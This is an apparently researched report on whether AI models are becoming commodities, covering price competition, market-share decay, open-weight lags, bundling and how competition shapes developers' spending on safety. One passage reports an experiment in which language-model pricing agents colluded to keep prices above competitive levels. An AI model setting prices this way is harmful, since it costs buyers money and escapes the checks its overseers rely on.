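# What AI developers compete on when their models become interchangeable, and what that does to safety

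## What it means for AI capability to become a commodity

Commoditization happens when buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable and choose among them mainly on price. Wheat, crude oil and computer memory are the usual examples. Investors and economists have argued over whether artificial intelligence is heading the same way since 2023, when someone leaked a Google memo making that case. Several companies now sell models of roughly similar ability. If customers stop caring which one they use, a company cannot win sales or keep its prices up through ability alone. It has to compete on price, a place inside software people already use, what the model remembers about them, habit or trust. Some of these forms of competition are good for users and some are not, and they give companies very different reasons to spend on safety.

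### What developers sell

A developer is a company that trains AI models and sells or releases them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training happens once per model and is very expensive. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Sellers usually bill inference by the token, a short piece of text, and quote prices per million tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tokens a customer sends cost less than the tokens the model writes because the model processes a prompt in a single pass but generates its answer step by step.

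Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here one more batch of tokens. It includes chip time and electricity but not training, which the developer has already paid for. A developer may also compete with other sellers of its own model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its answers), and any company with enough chips can sell inference on it.

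Frontier capability is what the strongest models available at a given time can do. The term is relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier without getting any worse.

Whether two models are interchangeable depends on the task, so AI capability can become a commodity for some uses and not others. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes someone who wants help with a medical diagnosis and can choose between two models. If both give answers of similar quality and use a similar number of tokens, a rational user takes the cheaper one. The number of tokens matters because a model that costs half as much per token but needs three times as many is more expensive overall. Two models that are equally good at diagnosis may also differ widely in how well they write software.

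### Better for everyone, or better for some

*Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton* (Schmutzler, 2025) defines two kinds of product differentiation by what buyers would choose if prices were equal. Differentiation is vertical if every buyer would pick the same product, and horizontal if each product would keep some buyers.

*On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) illustrates the difference between horizontal and vertical differentiation with two shops on a valley road. If both shops stand among the houses, they are horizontally differentiated, because people at each end prefer the shop nearer to them. If zoning rules instead force both shops beyond the last house, one further out than the other, they are vertically differentiated. Everybody then prefers the closer shop, and the distant one can survive only by charging less.

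A model is vertically better than another if it makes fewer mistakes at everything, at the same speed. The legal AI company Harvey found instead that the best model depended on the task. Harvey had built its product entirely on OpenAI's models, but in 2025 it tested others and found seven that beat its original system on legal work, three of them from other developers, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). A Google model was strongest at drafting and an OpenAI model at pre-trial analysis, and Harvey began sending different tasks to different developers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* concludes that the developers' models are complements rather than substitutes. That seems too strong, because Harvey still picks one model over another for any one drafting job. When a customer divides its work this finely, each developer has an advantage only in the tasks where its model leads, and only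 as large as that lead.

Horizontal differentiation gives a seller some power over price, because some customers stay when the price goes up. It also gives a developer with a slightly weaker model something to aim for. Schmutzler splits a product's value into an objective part that all buyers agree on, such as durability, and a subjective part, such as style, and notes that a firm with the inferior product may want to invest in shifting competition from vertical to horizontal differentiation. An AI developer could do this through tone, personality or a close fit with one profession, any of which can keep customers who know that a rival scores higher on tests.

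### Price competition between equal sellers

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked what happens when firms selling the same product compete by setting prices. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good models and each have a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens. Both start at $5. If A cuts its price to $4.99, it earns a cent less per million tokens but takes all of B's customers. B's best reply is to go slightly lower. The undercutting stops only at $2, where a developer that cut its price further would lose money on every sale and one that raised it would lose every customer. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate profits in theory, yet real industries with two sellers usually earn them.

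Now suppose A's model is worth $1 more per million tokens than B's to every buyer. If B charges $2, A can charge up to $3. At exactly $3 buyers are indifferent, and at a cent less they all choose A. In general, the better seller's price is the marginal cost plus the value of the quality gap. If B improves until the gap is worth 40 cents, the most A can charge drops to $2.40, and its margin shrinks from $1 to 40 cents even though its model is as good as before.

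The margin has to cover all the costs that marginal cost leaves out. Suppose A spent $1 billion on training. At a margin of $1 per million tokens, A recovers the money after selling 1,000 trillion tokens. At ten cents, A has to sell ten times as many, and at zero, no volume is enough. *Up the Stack*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur, does a similar calculation for the whole industry. It starts with the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that forecasters expect companies to invest in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recouping that over five years at a 5 percent net margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

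Differences in taste change the result considerably. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, but buyers range evenly from those who would pay $1 extra for A to those who would pay $1 extra for B. If everyone still wants to buy from one of them, both sellers charge $3 under Schmutzler's pricing formula. A seller that cuts its price now wins over only the buyers near the middle, and it earns less from every customer it already had. If the range of tastes shrinks to ten cents either way, the price falls to $2.10. Two developers with equal models can therefore both earn a margin if their customers care which one they get.

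### What the result depends on

Bertrand's result depends on several conditions holding at once. Narayanan and Kapur argue that the sale of inference meets these conditions unusually closely, so they expect its price to approach marginal cost in the long run. Their argument is stronger for some conditions than for others.

- The products must be equal, and buyers must be able to see that they are. Narayanan and Kapur point to the hundreds of public tests on which the leading models cluster near the top. Yet even identical models can make unequal products: Demirer and colleagues found hosts charging very different prices for the same open-weight model, with faster hosts tending to charge more.
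- Costs must be similar. If A can serve a million tokens for $1.50 while B needs $2, A charges just under $2 and takes the market at a profit.
- Each seller needs spare capacity. When the cheaper seller cannot serve everyone, the buyers left over have to pay the dearer one, and prices stay above cost. Narayanan and Kapur consider today's shortage of computing power temporary. They acknowledge that the research firm SemiAnalysis disagrees and expects scarcity to keep margins high.
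- Switching must be easy. Software that routes requests to any developer's model has removed most of the technical work. But Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyze a company that has learned the quirks of one family of models and would have to learn another's from scratch.
- The sellers must not collude. Narayanan and Kapur think collusion very unlikely, because cheaper models just behind the frontier would undercut any agreement.

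That last argument applies better to deliberate agreements than to pricing software, which can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models from four developers set prices for four competing firms in a simulated market. Some models colluded more readily than others. The experiment did not test how developers set their own token prices, so it shows only that prices can stay high without anyone conspiring.

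Each of the other ways developers compete breaks one of these conditions. A model that remembers a user's projects is better for that user than an equally capable model that doesn't, so the products are no longer equal. Switching is harder when users have formed habits or when an assistant comes installed in their company's office software. Advertising income offsets costs, so a developer that earns 50 cents from advertisers on every million tokens can charge users $1.50 and still cover a marginal cost of $2. Trust matters most where buyers cannot judge the quality of an answer even after receiving it, because they may pay more for a familiar name even when the models are equal.

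### Converging while improving, and converging at a standstill

"The models have converged" can describe a market where rivals stay close together while all of them keep improving, or one where they are close because progress has slowed or stopped. Developers would have different incentives in these two markets, even if the gap between A and B were the same 40 cents in both.

While everyone is improving, a model's value depends on what its rivals release next. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, work this out for a marketplace where buyers can change models with almost no effort. If prices stay constant and rivals keep pace with the frontier, a model that stays as it is loses market share at the rate

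θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the model's own share and g is the speed at which the frontier advances. They estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, which means that a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold. Suppose, to pick a number, that the frontier advances by 0.02 standard deviations a week. A model with a tenth of the market then loses about 5 percent of its share each week, and half of it in 14 weeks. The real figure for leading models on that marketplace is close to 12.

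In this kind of competition, a developer draws buyers away from a rival by releasing a better model at a similar price, rather than by cutting prices as in Bertrand's price war. Zhang and colleagues find that the list prices of existing models rarely change. In the example, B releases a model worth $1.50 more and still charges $3, instead of cutting its price to $2. Buyers gain either way, but A can recover only by releasing a better model of its own. Narayanan and Kapur describe developers as being on an "upgrade treadmill", spending all their revenue and more on training.

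This makes delay expensive, and safety work often means delaying a release. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a developer holds back small improvements until the gain justifies the fixed cost of a release, which includes evaluation and safety work. The higher that cost, the longer the developer waits between releases. A developer that skips a month of extra testing therefore saves the cost of the testing and keeps customers it would have lost while still offering its older model.

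When model progress stalls, A has little reason to rush, because no rival is about to make its model obsolete. But A also can't count on a new lead to restore its profit margin, so the money for safety research has to come from somewhere else. Developers in such a market make money by lowering the cost of inference and keeping their customers. Narayanan and Kapur expect the industry to reach this point once massive training runs stop producing better models, though they expect AI to keep improving in other ways, such as through better tools around the models.

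For some uses, buyers may stop paying for more capability long before frontier models stop improving. On the marketplace Zhang and colleagues studied, a leading model in programming loses half its share in about nine weeks, while a leading model in translation keeps its share. This suggests that translation buyers already have as much capability as they are willing to pay for, so a developer can simultaneously face demand for better models in one use and not in another.

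### Three kinds of harm

Competition can affect safety through three kinds of harm. Harm to users includes bad medical advice, flattery that leads to a poor decision, and habits they would rather not have. Harm to third parties, who are neither buyer nor seller, is what economists call an externality. It can come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to write scam messages, or from error, as when faulty AI-written code exposes hospital patients' records. Catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. It may begin as misuse or error, but nobody can compensate the victims or correct the mistake afterwards.

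Users who notice that a model treats them badly can switch to a competitor, so the developer loses revenue. But someone scammed with the help of a model isn't the customer and can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Buyers also have little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe, because one purchase barely changes the odds.

The two sellers at $2 show how this affects safety investment, meaning the money, computing power and staff time a developer spends, or the delay it accepts, to make a model less likely to cause harm. Suppose A adds a filter that catches scam messages and costs ten cents per million tokens to run. Honest buyers get nothing from it, so they will not pay $2.10 when B charges $2, and A must drop the filter or lose its customers. If the filter caught mistakes in users' own work, and users could tell, they might well pay the extra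 ten cents. If a law required both sellers to run the scam filter, both would charge $2.10 and neither would lose customers to the other.

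## How interchangeable the leading models are

The two sellers stuck at $2 had equally good models, and their buyers knew it. Real developers' models differ widely on some tasks but are hard to tell apart on others. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to the models of nearly every major developer. A buyer there can switch models by editing one string of text in a program, and pays the developer's list price plus a small fee. Few customers can switch so easily, so if models have become interchangeable, OpenRouter's buyers should be among the first to treat them that way.

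### Why buyers leave a model

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the marketplace's history from 437 archived copies of its web pages. Their records cover 358 model versions, each a fixed set of trained parameters, from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Weekly traffic grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens over that period. They also collected each version's list price and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all the widely used models through the same tests.

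Sixty-two of the versions were frontier versions, meaning they ranked in the top tenth for capability when they appeared. Zhang and colleagues measure each version's decline from four weeks after its first sales, to give early customers time to adopt it. The median frontier version loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and about 96 percent in a year. Its revenue in dollars falls less, because the whole marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. The median version still on sale after a year earned 8 percent less than at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the industry's. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, that version would have earned 67 to 78 percent less.

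To work out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed kept a constant appeal. On that assumption, when all of these versions lose share together, the alternatives must have improved, and the newer versions' shares show which ones did. By this method, rival developers' newer versions took about four fifths of the share a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 10 to 14 percent, and price changes explained almost none of the loss.

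The four-fifths estimate depends on the assumptions. Using versions at least a year old as the fixed point lowers rivals' share of the loss to 53 percent, though few such versions existed early in the period. If buyers tend to stay with one developer, its own newer versions account for about a third of the loss. Demirer and colleagues found some loyalty of this kind in 2025, when new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family drew most of their traffic from earlier Sonnets and little from other developers. Rivals probably account for somewhat less than four fifths of the loss, but they are still the main reason a version declines.

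Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, while rivals were also releasing comparable models. OpenAI's GPT-4o climbed to 18 percent, then fell in steps as rivals released new models, to under 1 percent a year after launch.

The lead also passes between companies. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. The ten most used models at the end of that year were all less than ten months old.

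OpenRouter's buyers switch models often, but mostly for a better model rather than a lower price, so their switching doesn't show that models have become commodities. Capability still matters a great deal to them, even though no model keeps its advantage.

### Prices fall when new models arrive

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 percent a year, after adjusting for speed and other features. Almost all of the fall comes from new versions that offer more for the money. Developers changed a version's list price in only 3.5 percent of the weeks it was on sale, and for heavily used versions the changes went up as often as down. The average price buyers paid per token fell by just 17 percent a year, so buyers took most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

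Anthropic's latest release follows the pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 is stronger than Fable 5.1 and 20 percent cheaper. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens.

Price cuts alone attract far fewer customers than in Bertrand's market. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sell the same model and tracked how traffic responded to day-to-day changes in one host's price. They estimate an elasticity just above one, so a 10 percent price cut brings in slightly more than 10 percent more tokens and leaves revenue roughly unchanged.

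That is a short-run figure, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take five and a half weeks to complete half of any adjustment. Their own estimates of the full response to price, which compare different models, range from about 0.7 to 2. Even the upper end would leave sellers with considerable power over price. They put the median gross margin at 73 percent, so a seller with that margin spends about 54 cents to supply a batch of tokens it sells for $2.

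Hosting open-weight models comes much closer to the textbook case of interchangeable products. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Two days later, nine hosts were selling it, according to the price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The cheapest charged $0.90 for input and $2.70 for output, compared with Amazon's $1 and $3, and at least two others charged exactly what Amazon did.

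### Where capability still decides

OpenRouter sorts its traffic by use, and how fast a frontier version loses share depends heavily on the use. The table shows how long such a version takes to lose half its share of the tokens in each category. Zhang and colleagues report the figures counted from week four. The last column counts from the version's best week instead and is calculated from the ratios in their results.

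| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life from week four | Half-life from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Legal | 1% | 22 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Health | 1% | 38 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | no decline | about 60 weeks |

Buyers who use models for programming replace them fastest. They have good reason to, because a difference in reliability that is hard to notice in a single answer can greatly change how often a long job succeeds. A program that writes and tests code on its own may take a hundred steps to finish a job. If its model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes all hundred without an error in 37 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it does so in 13 percent.

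A translation usually takes one step, and readers can tolerate a slightly clumsy sentence. Demirer and colleagues found that people mostly used models well behind the frontier for translation and role-play, but used models close to it for programming. This is further evidence that translation buyers already have as much capability as they want.

The half-life for role-play depends heavily on where the count starts. It is seven months from week four but about 12 weeks from the peak, which is not far from technology's. The gap is partly because role-play users take up new models slowly, so the count from week four includes a long rise as well as the later fall. Counting from the peak makes the half-life look too short, because a version's best week is partly luck. The seven-month figure could reflect indifference to newer models or attachment to a particular character, but the contrast between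 role-play and the middle of the table is not reliable. The contrast between programming and translation is more reliable, because programming is the fastest and translation the slowest on both counts.

An older model's market share can also decline slowly because checking a replacement is expensive. A hospital or law firm that has checked one model carefully may keep it for a year for this reason, even if it would prefer the newer one. We therefore can't tell from market shares whether buyers are satisfied with the model they use.

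That problem is greater outside OpenRouter, which doesn't include large companies on negotiated contracts or the developers' own consumer apps. Among firms that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that the share using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their traffic to one model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing work among models. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect models to lose enterprise customers more slowly than the marketplace figures imply.

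### Similar scores, different strengths

Models can have similar overall scores and still be good at different things. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) measure overall scores and particular strengths separately, using ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

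Overall scores have converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also improved most where they were weakest. When a developer trailed its best rival by 10 more points, its next release improved by 4.8 points more.

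To compare strengths, Raman and colleagues adjusted for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty. Across all pairs of developers, the resulting profiles of strengths and weaknesses were hardly more alike than chance would produce, whereas they should be similar if every developer were converging on the same kind of model. Still, Google's and Meta's models formed one cluster, relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's formed another. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

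The leading models have become more equal but still differ in their strengths, which leaves their sellers some room for profit. That room may be small, because the differences have been shrinking in the later part of the period, and Raman and colleagues warn that a distinct profile on a leaderboard may not matter to users in practice. Votes on chat answers are also an incomplete measure, because a voter can judge tone and clarity in a minute but cannot easily tell which of two models would have finished a week-long software project.

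### How far behind the open-weight models are

The further open-weight models fall behind closed ones, the less they hold down the price of closed models. In *The Epoch Brief* (May 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. It also reported a gap of 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and slightly wider than in October 2025.

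*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer measure of the lag, counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

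The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts open models six to seven months behind at hacking and computer security. They were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar material, so private tests are probably the better guide to performance on new work.

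Amazon's own results for Ergo show the same split. Amazon (2026) compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most coding. These are the percentages of tasks each completed, or the score where the test gives one:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| Automating business tasks, public | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 |
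| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |

The first two rows give a buyer no reason to pay extra for Opus, but Opus succeeds almost three times as often on the last. The private tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so their selection should favor Ergo if it favors any model, yet Ergo is still far behind. Ergo does beat Anthropic's previous-generation model, Opus 4.8, which completed 40.8 percent of the private software tasks. A customer who was content with Opus 4.8 can now get a better model with open weights.

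Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 per private software task. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that this was a tenth of the cost of Opus, which would make an Opus attempt about $14. Opus fails 20 fewer tasks per hundred, so the extra $12.70 per task pays for itself once a failure costs more than about $64 to find and repair, roughly an hour of a programmer's time. Ergo is the better choice for a company that can check results automatically and retry, while Opus suits one whose engineers must find the mistakes themselves.

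This also helps explain why open models have not gained more of the market despite their lower prices. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet accounted for less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, put the share at about a third by late that year. If test scores captured everything buyers wanted, models that much cheaper should have had a far larger share.

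The best open models are no longer so cheap. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, with Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 cost 3.3 times as much per token as Kimi K3, but only 2.3 times as much to run through the same tests, because Kimi K3 used more tokens.

Investors seem to have viewed Kimi K3 mainly as a threat to other open models. Around its release, shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35 and 17 percent, while futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5 and 2 percent. Other news was also moving markets in those days, so Taboga does not attribute the falls to the release alone.

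### The case that the frontier is still pulling away

The strongest evidence against commoditization comes from difficult work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as the human professional did. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), against about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. The best system scored 2.5 percent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025.

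The same three models are within four points of each other on DeepSWE. In Amazon's comparison, Fable 5.2 scores slightly below Ergo on GDPval-AA, a test of shorter professional tasks. Tests on which most models already do well cannot show how much better the best one is, so close scores on them are weak evidence that the models are equal. Fable 5.2 would be about twice as likely to deliver a client's freelance project. OpenAI now sells a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current gap may be smaller.

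Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by such a model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Two developers whose products look equal may therefore have very different models in-house, and the one ahead can delay its release until a rival catches up. Raschka says his lag figures have the same limitation, since closed developers may have reached each score privately before selling a model that matched it.

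A lead in unreleased models is more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer can use its best model to build the next one before competitors have access to either. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed unaided an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. If the strongest model helps its owner most, leads could start to grow instead of shrinking, which would matter for catastrophic risk as well as for prices.

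Developers' leads have so far closed slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put one developer ahead of the other leading ones, its lead took roughly 12 to 17 months to halve. That is four to six times as long as a single version takes to lose half its revenue share. A developer keeps its data, methods and staff when its latest model goes out of date, and these are harder for rivals to match. But all the leading developers now use AI in their research, and if it helps them equally, no one gains on the others. The market data end in October 2026, too early to show which effect is larger.

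Closed developers have to keep improving their models to keep their market share. In Zhang and colleagues' model, if all of them stopped improving and open-weight models kept improving at their present pace, each would lose about 41 percent of its market share in a year.

### Verdict by type of use

Selling inference on an open-weight model is already close to a commodity business, with many hosts offering the same model at almost the same price. Among the uses of AI models, translation comes closest to this. Translation buyers make do with models well behind the frontier and keep them for a long time, so a developer gains more from lowering its costs than from making the model more capable.

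Models aren't interchangeable to people who buy them for role-play, even though these buyers don't insist on the most capable one. Style matters in fiction and conversation, and some developers have kept an advantage in creative writing for years.

Short coding jobs and routine office tasks are becoming commodities. Open models match closed ones on many public tests of this work, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. Customers will probably choose a model on price when they can easily check its work. Closed models still do better on the private tests of work that is hard to check.

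The leading models are not interchangeable for long programming projects, research, or the kind of work freelancers do. Anthropic can charge $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 while Ergo sells for $3, because a failed project costs the customer far more than the tokens. The developer with the most recent release has the advantage, which may last only a few months.

The evidence is inconclusive for law, finance and health, where customers may be slow to switch because they are satisfied or because checking a new model takes a lot of work. The marketplace data doesn't cover consumer chatbots. Their developers usually move everyone to a new default model when it is released, so an old version can lose all its traffic without any subscriber choosing to switch.

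## How software companies keep profits when the core product is interchangeable

A developer whose model is no better than its rivals' can still make money by selling something built around the model. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to do this, as software companies have for decades. They start from what happened to the companies that built earlier kinds of infrastructure.

### Who profited from railroads and fiber

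Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that required huge investment. In four of them (railroads, electricity, telecoms and airlines), most of the benefit went to other people. American railroads did well at first because demand exceeded track capacity. By one estimate, capital invested in them returned 15 percent a year through 1860, counting indirect gains. Then capacity caught up, competition cut margins and many railroads went bankrupt. Telecoms repeated the cycle in the late 1990s. Network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit.

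The big winners were often customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel using a supply chain that the railroads made possible.

Sellers of enterprise software, meaning programs sold to organizations, have done far better, keeping gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: another copy costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and the code stays useful long enough to repay what it cost to write. AI models lack all three advantages, because each answer uses chip time, many buyers can switch easily, and a leading model is overtaken within months. Zhang and colleagues estimated a median gross margin of 73 percent for models on OpenRouter, which is close to that of enterprise software, but a model developer soon has to pay for a replacement model, while a software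 company can spread its development costs over decades.

Two of the six industries partly escaped. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, made their business less of a commodity by adding services that work only on their own platforms, fees for moving data out, and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. The chipmaker TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure builder needs either a near-monopoly or a business that works like software. They doubt that any AI developer will monopolize the frontier, so they expect developers to become more like software companies.

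In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar puts more weight on regulation. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railroad mileage, yet the owners still struggled to pay their debts. The law eventually limited what they could charge, so a railroad could not take a share of a successful farmer's profits. It also couldn't easily tell which farms were doing best and had little ability to run a farm itself. AI suppliers face no such limits on rates. They can see from their traffic which customers' products are succeeding, and they already sell competing products.

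American airlines have set their own domestic fares for decades and still have thin margins, so competition can apparently keep margins thin without price regulation. But even if competition also explains the railroads' thin margins, Kshirsagar is right that AI suppliers can watch and enter their customers' businesses in a way that railroads could not.

### From tokens to digital workers

People in the industry describe AI as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then data centers, then models, then the products people use, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Narayanan and Kapur, ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. In early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its money by selling other companies access to its models for use in their programs.

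Above these products, Narayanan and Kapur place software that works from a company's own records, and above that, agents sold as "digital workers". In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which may be the first of these agents from a major developer. An agent that works with every team in a company would learn a lot that nobody has written down, so it would be hard to replace. Its developer could also compete for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Developers also sell help with reorganizing a company's work around AI.

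Selling applications built on their models gives developers two of software's three advantages. Customers find it harder to leave, and the records and instructions they have built up remain useful when the developer replaces the model. Developers don't get the third advantage, a low cost of serving each customer, because every answer still uses chip time.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, shows how much developers need from these businesses. In the spring of 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. If investors want a 15 percent annual return and the companies eventually turn 25 percent of their revenue into free cash, the two would need combined revenue of about $2.8 trillion a year within ten years to justify those valuations. With a 10 percent return and a 40 percent cash margin, they would need $733 billion.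 Their combined revenue at the time was running at a little over $70 billion a year. Neither margin is plausible if competition pushes prices down to marginal cost, so the valuations make sense only if developers avoid Bertrand's price war.

### Bundling and defaults

A company bundles when it includes a second product with one that customers already pay for. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant in the Microsoft 365 office suite, and Google puts Gemini in Workspace.

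Suppose an employer values an independent assistant at $25 a month per worker. If the employer had no other assistant, it would gain $5 by buying this one for $20. But if its office suite already includes an assistant worth $15 to it, at no visible extra charge, the independent one adds only $10 of value, so its developer must charge less than $10. If the independent assistant costs $12 to run, the developer can't sell it at a profit, and the employer keeps using the suite's assistant even though it is worse. The suite's owner can recover its own costs when it negotiates the contract renewal.

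But bundling AI costs more than bundling ordinary software. Another copy of a spreadsheet program costs the seller almost nothing, but a worker who asks a bundled assistant twice as many questions uses about twice as much chip time and pays nothing more. The seller therefore has a reason to use a cheaper model or limit use. An independent developer can survive competition from a bundle if its model is much better at difficult work, so bundling threatens independent developers most in routine tasks, where the models are closest to equal.

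Sellers can also compete to be the default, the option people get without having to compare alternatives. According to the investor Tunguz, Salesforce made Claude the default model in its customer-management software and in Slack, its workplace messaging service, in August 2026.

A software company can charge AI developers to make their model the default in its product. If two developers have equally good models and the default position would bring either one $100 million a year in profit, each will bid up to nearly $100 million a year, and the software company ends up with almost all the profit. A developer gains from a default only if its model is better or it owns the software. Google has both a leading model and Workspace, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on other companies to reach office workers.

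Anthropic's accounts show that 47 percent of its 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, where a cloud company's customers can add other firms' software to their existing bill. Peterson reports that the marketplaces took about 16 percent of those sales, or $351 million. Cloud companies also sell Anthropic its computing power and may offer competing models.

### Engineers inside the customer

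Forward-deployed engineers work with a customer to fit software to its business. They connect the developer's model to the customer's internal records, decide with managers which tasks to automate, and redesign work around the model. A rival with an equally good model would have to repeat much of this work, so the customer has a reason to stay. The engineers also learn what a finished task is worth to the customer, which the developer has to know before it can charge for results.

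In May 2026, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned business for this work. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027.

Customers pay for deployment partly because it takes skilled people, which also makes it expensive to expand. Peterson compares it with the consulting firm Accenture, which generated $10.9 billion in cash in its 2025 financial year. In the more demanding of his two scenarios, OpenAI alone needs $330 billion a year, and a business the size of Accenture would supply about 3 percent of that. Deployment therefore makes more sense as a way to sell tokens and subscriptions than as a main source of profit.

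### Making the other product cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, such as printers and ink. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that smart companies try to commoditize their complements, because customers who pay less for one product can pay more for the other. Suppose a job worth $10 to a customer requires both a model and chip time. The customer will pay at most $6 for the chip time if the model costs $4, but up to $10 if the model is free.

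This gives Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, a reason to pay for open-weight models. Nvidia has committed $26 billion to them over five years, according to Tunguz, who sees the spending as a defense against Nvidia's own cloud customers. If a few closed developers and cloud companies controlled all the good models, they could bargain harder over chip prices or move more work to their own chips. Amazon may have had a similar reason to release Ergo's weights, since companies that run the model need computers, which Amazon rents out.

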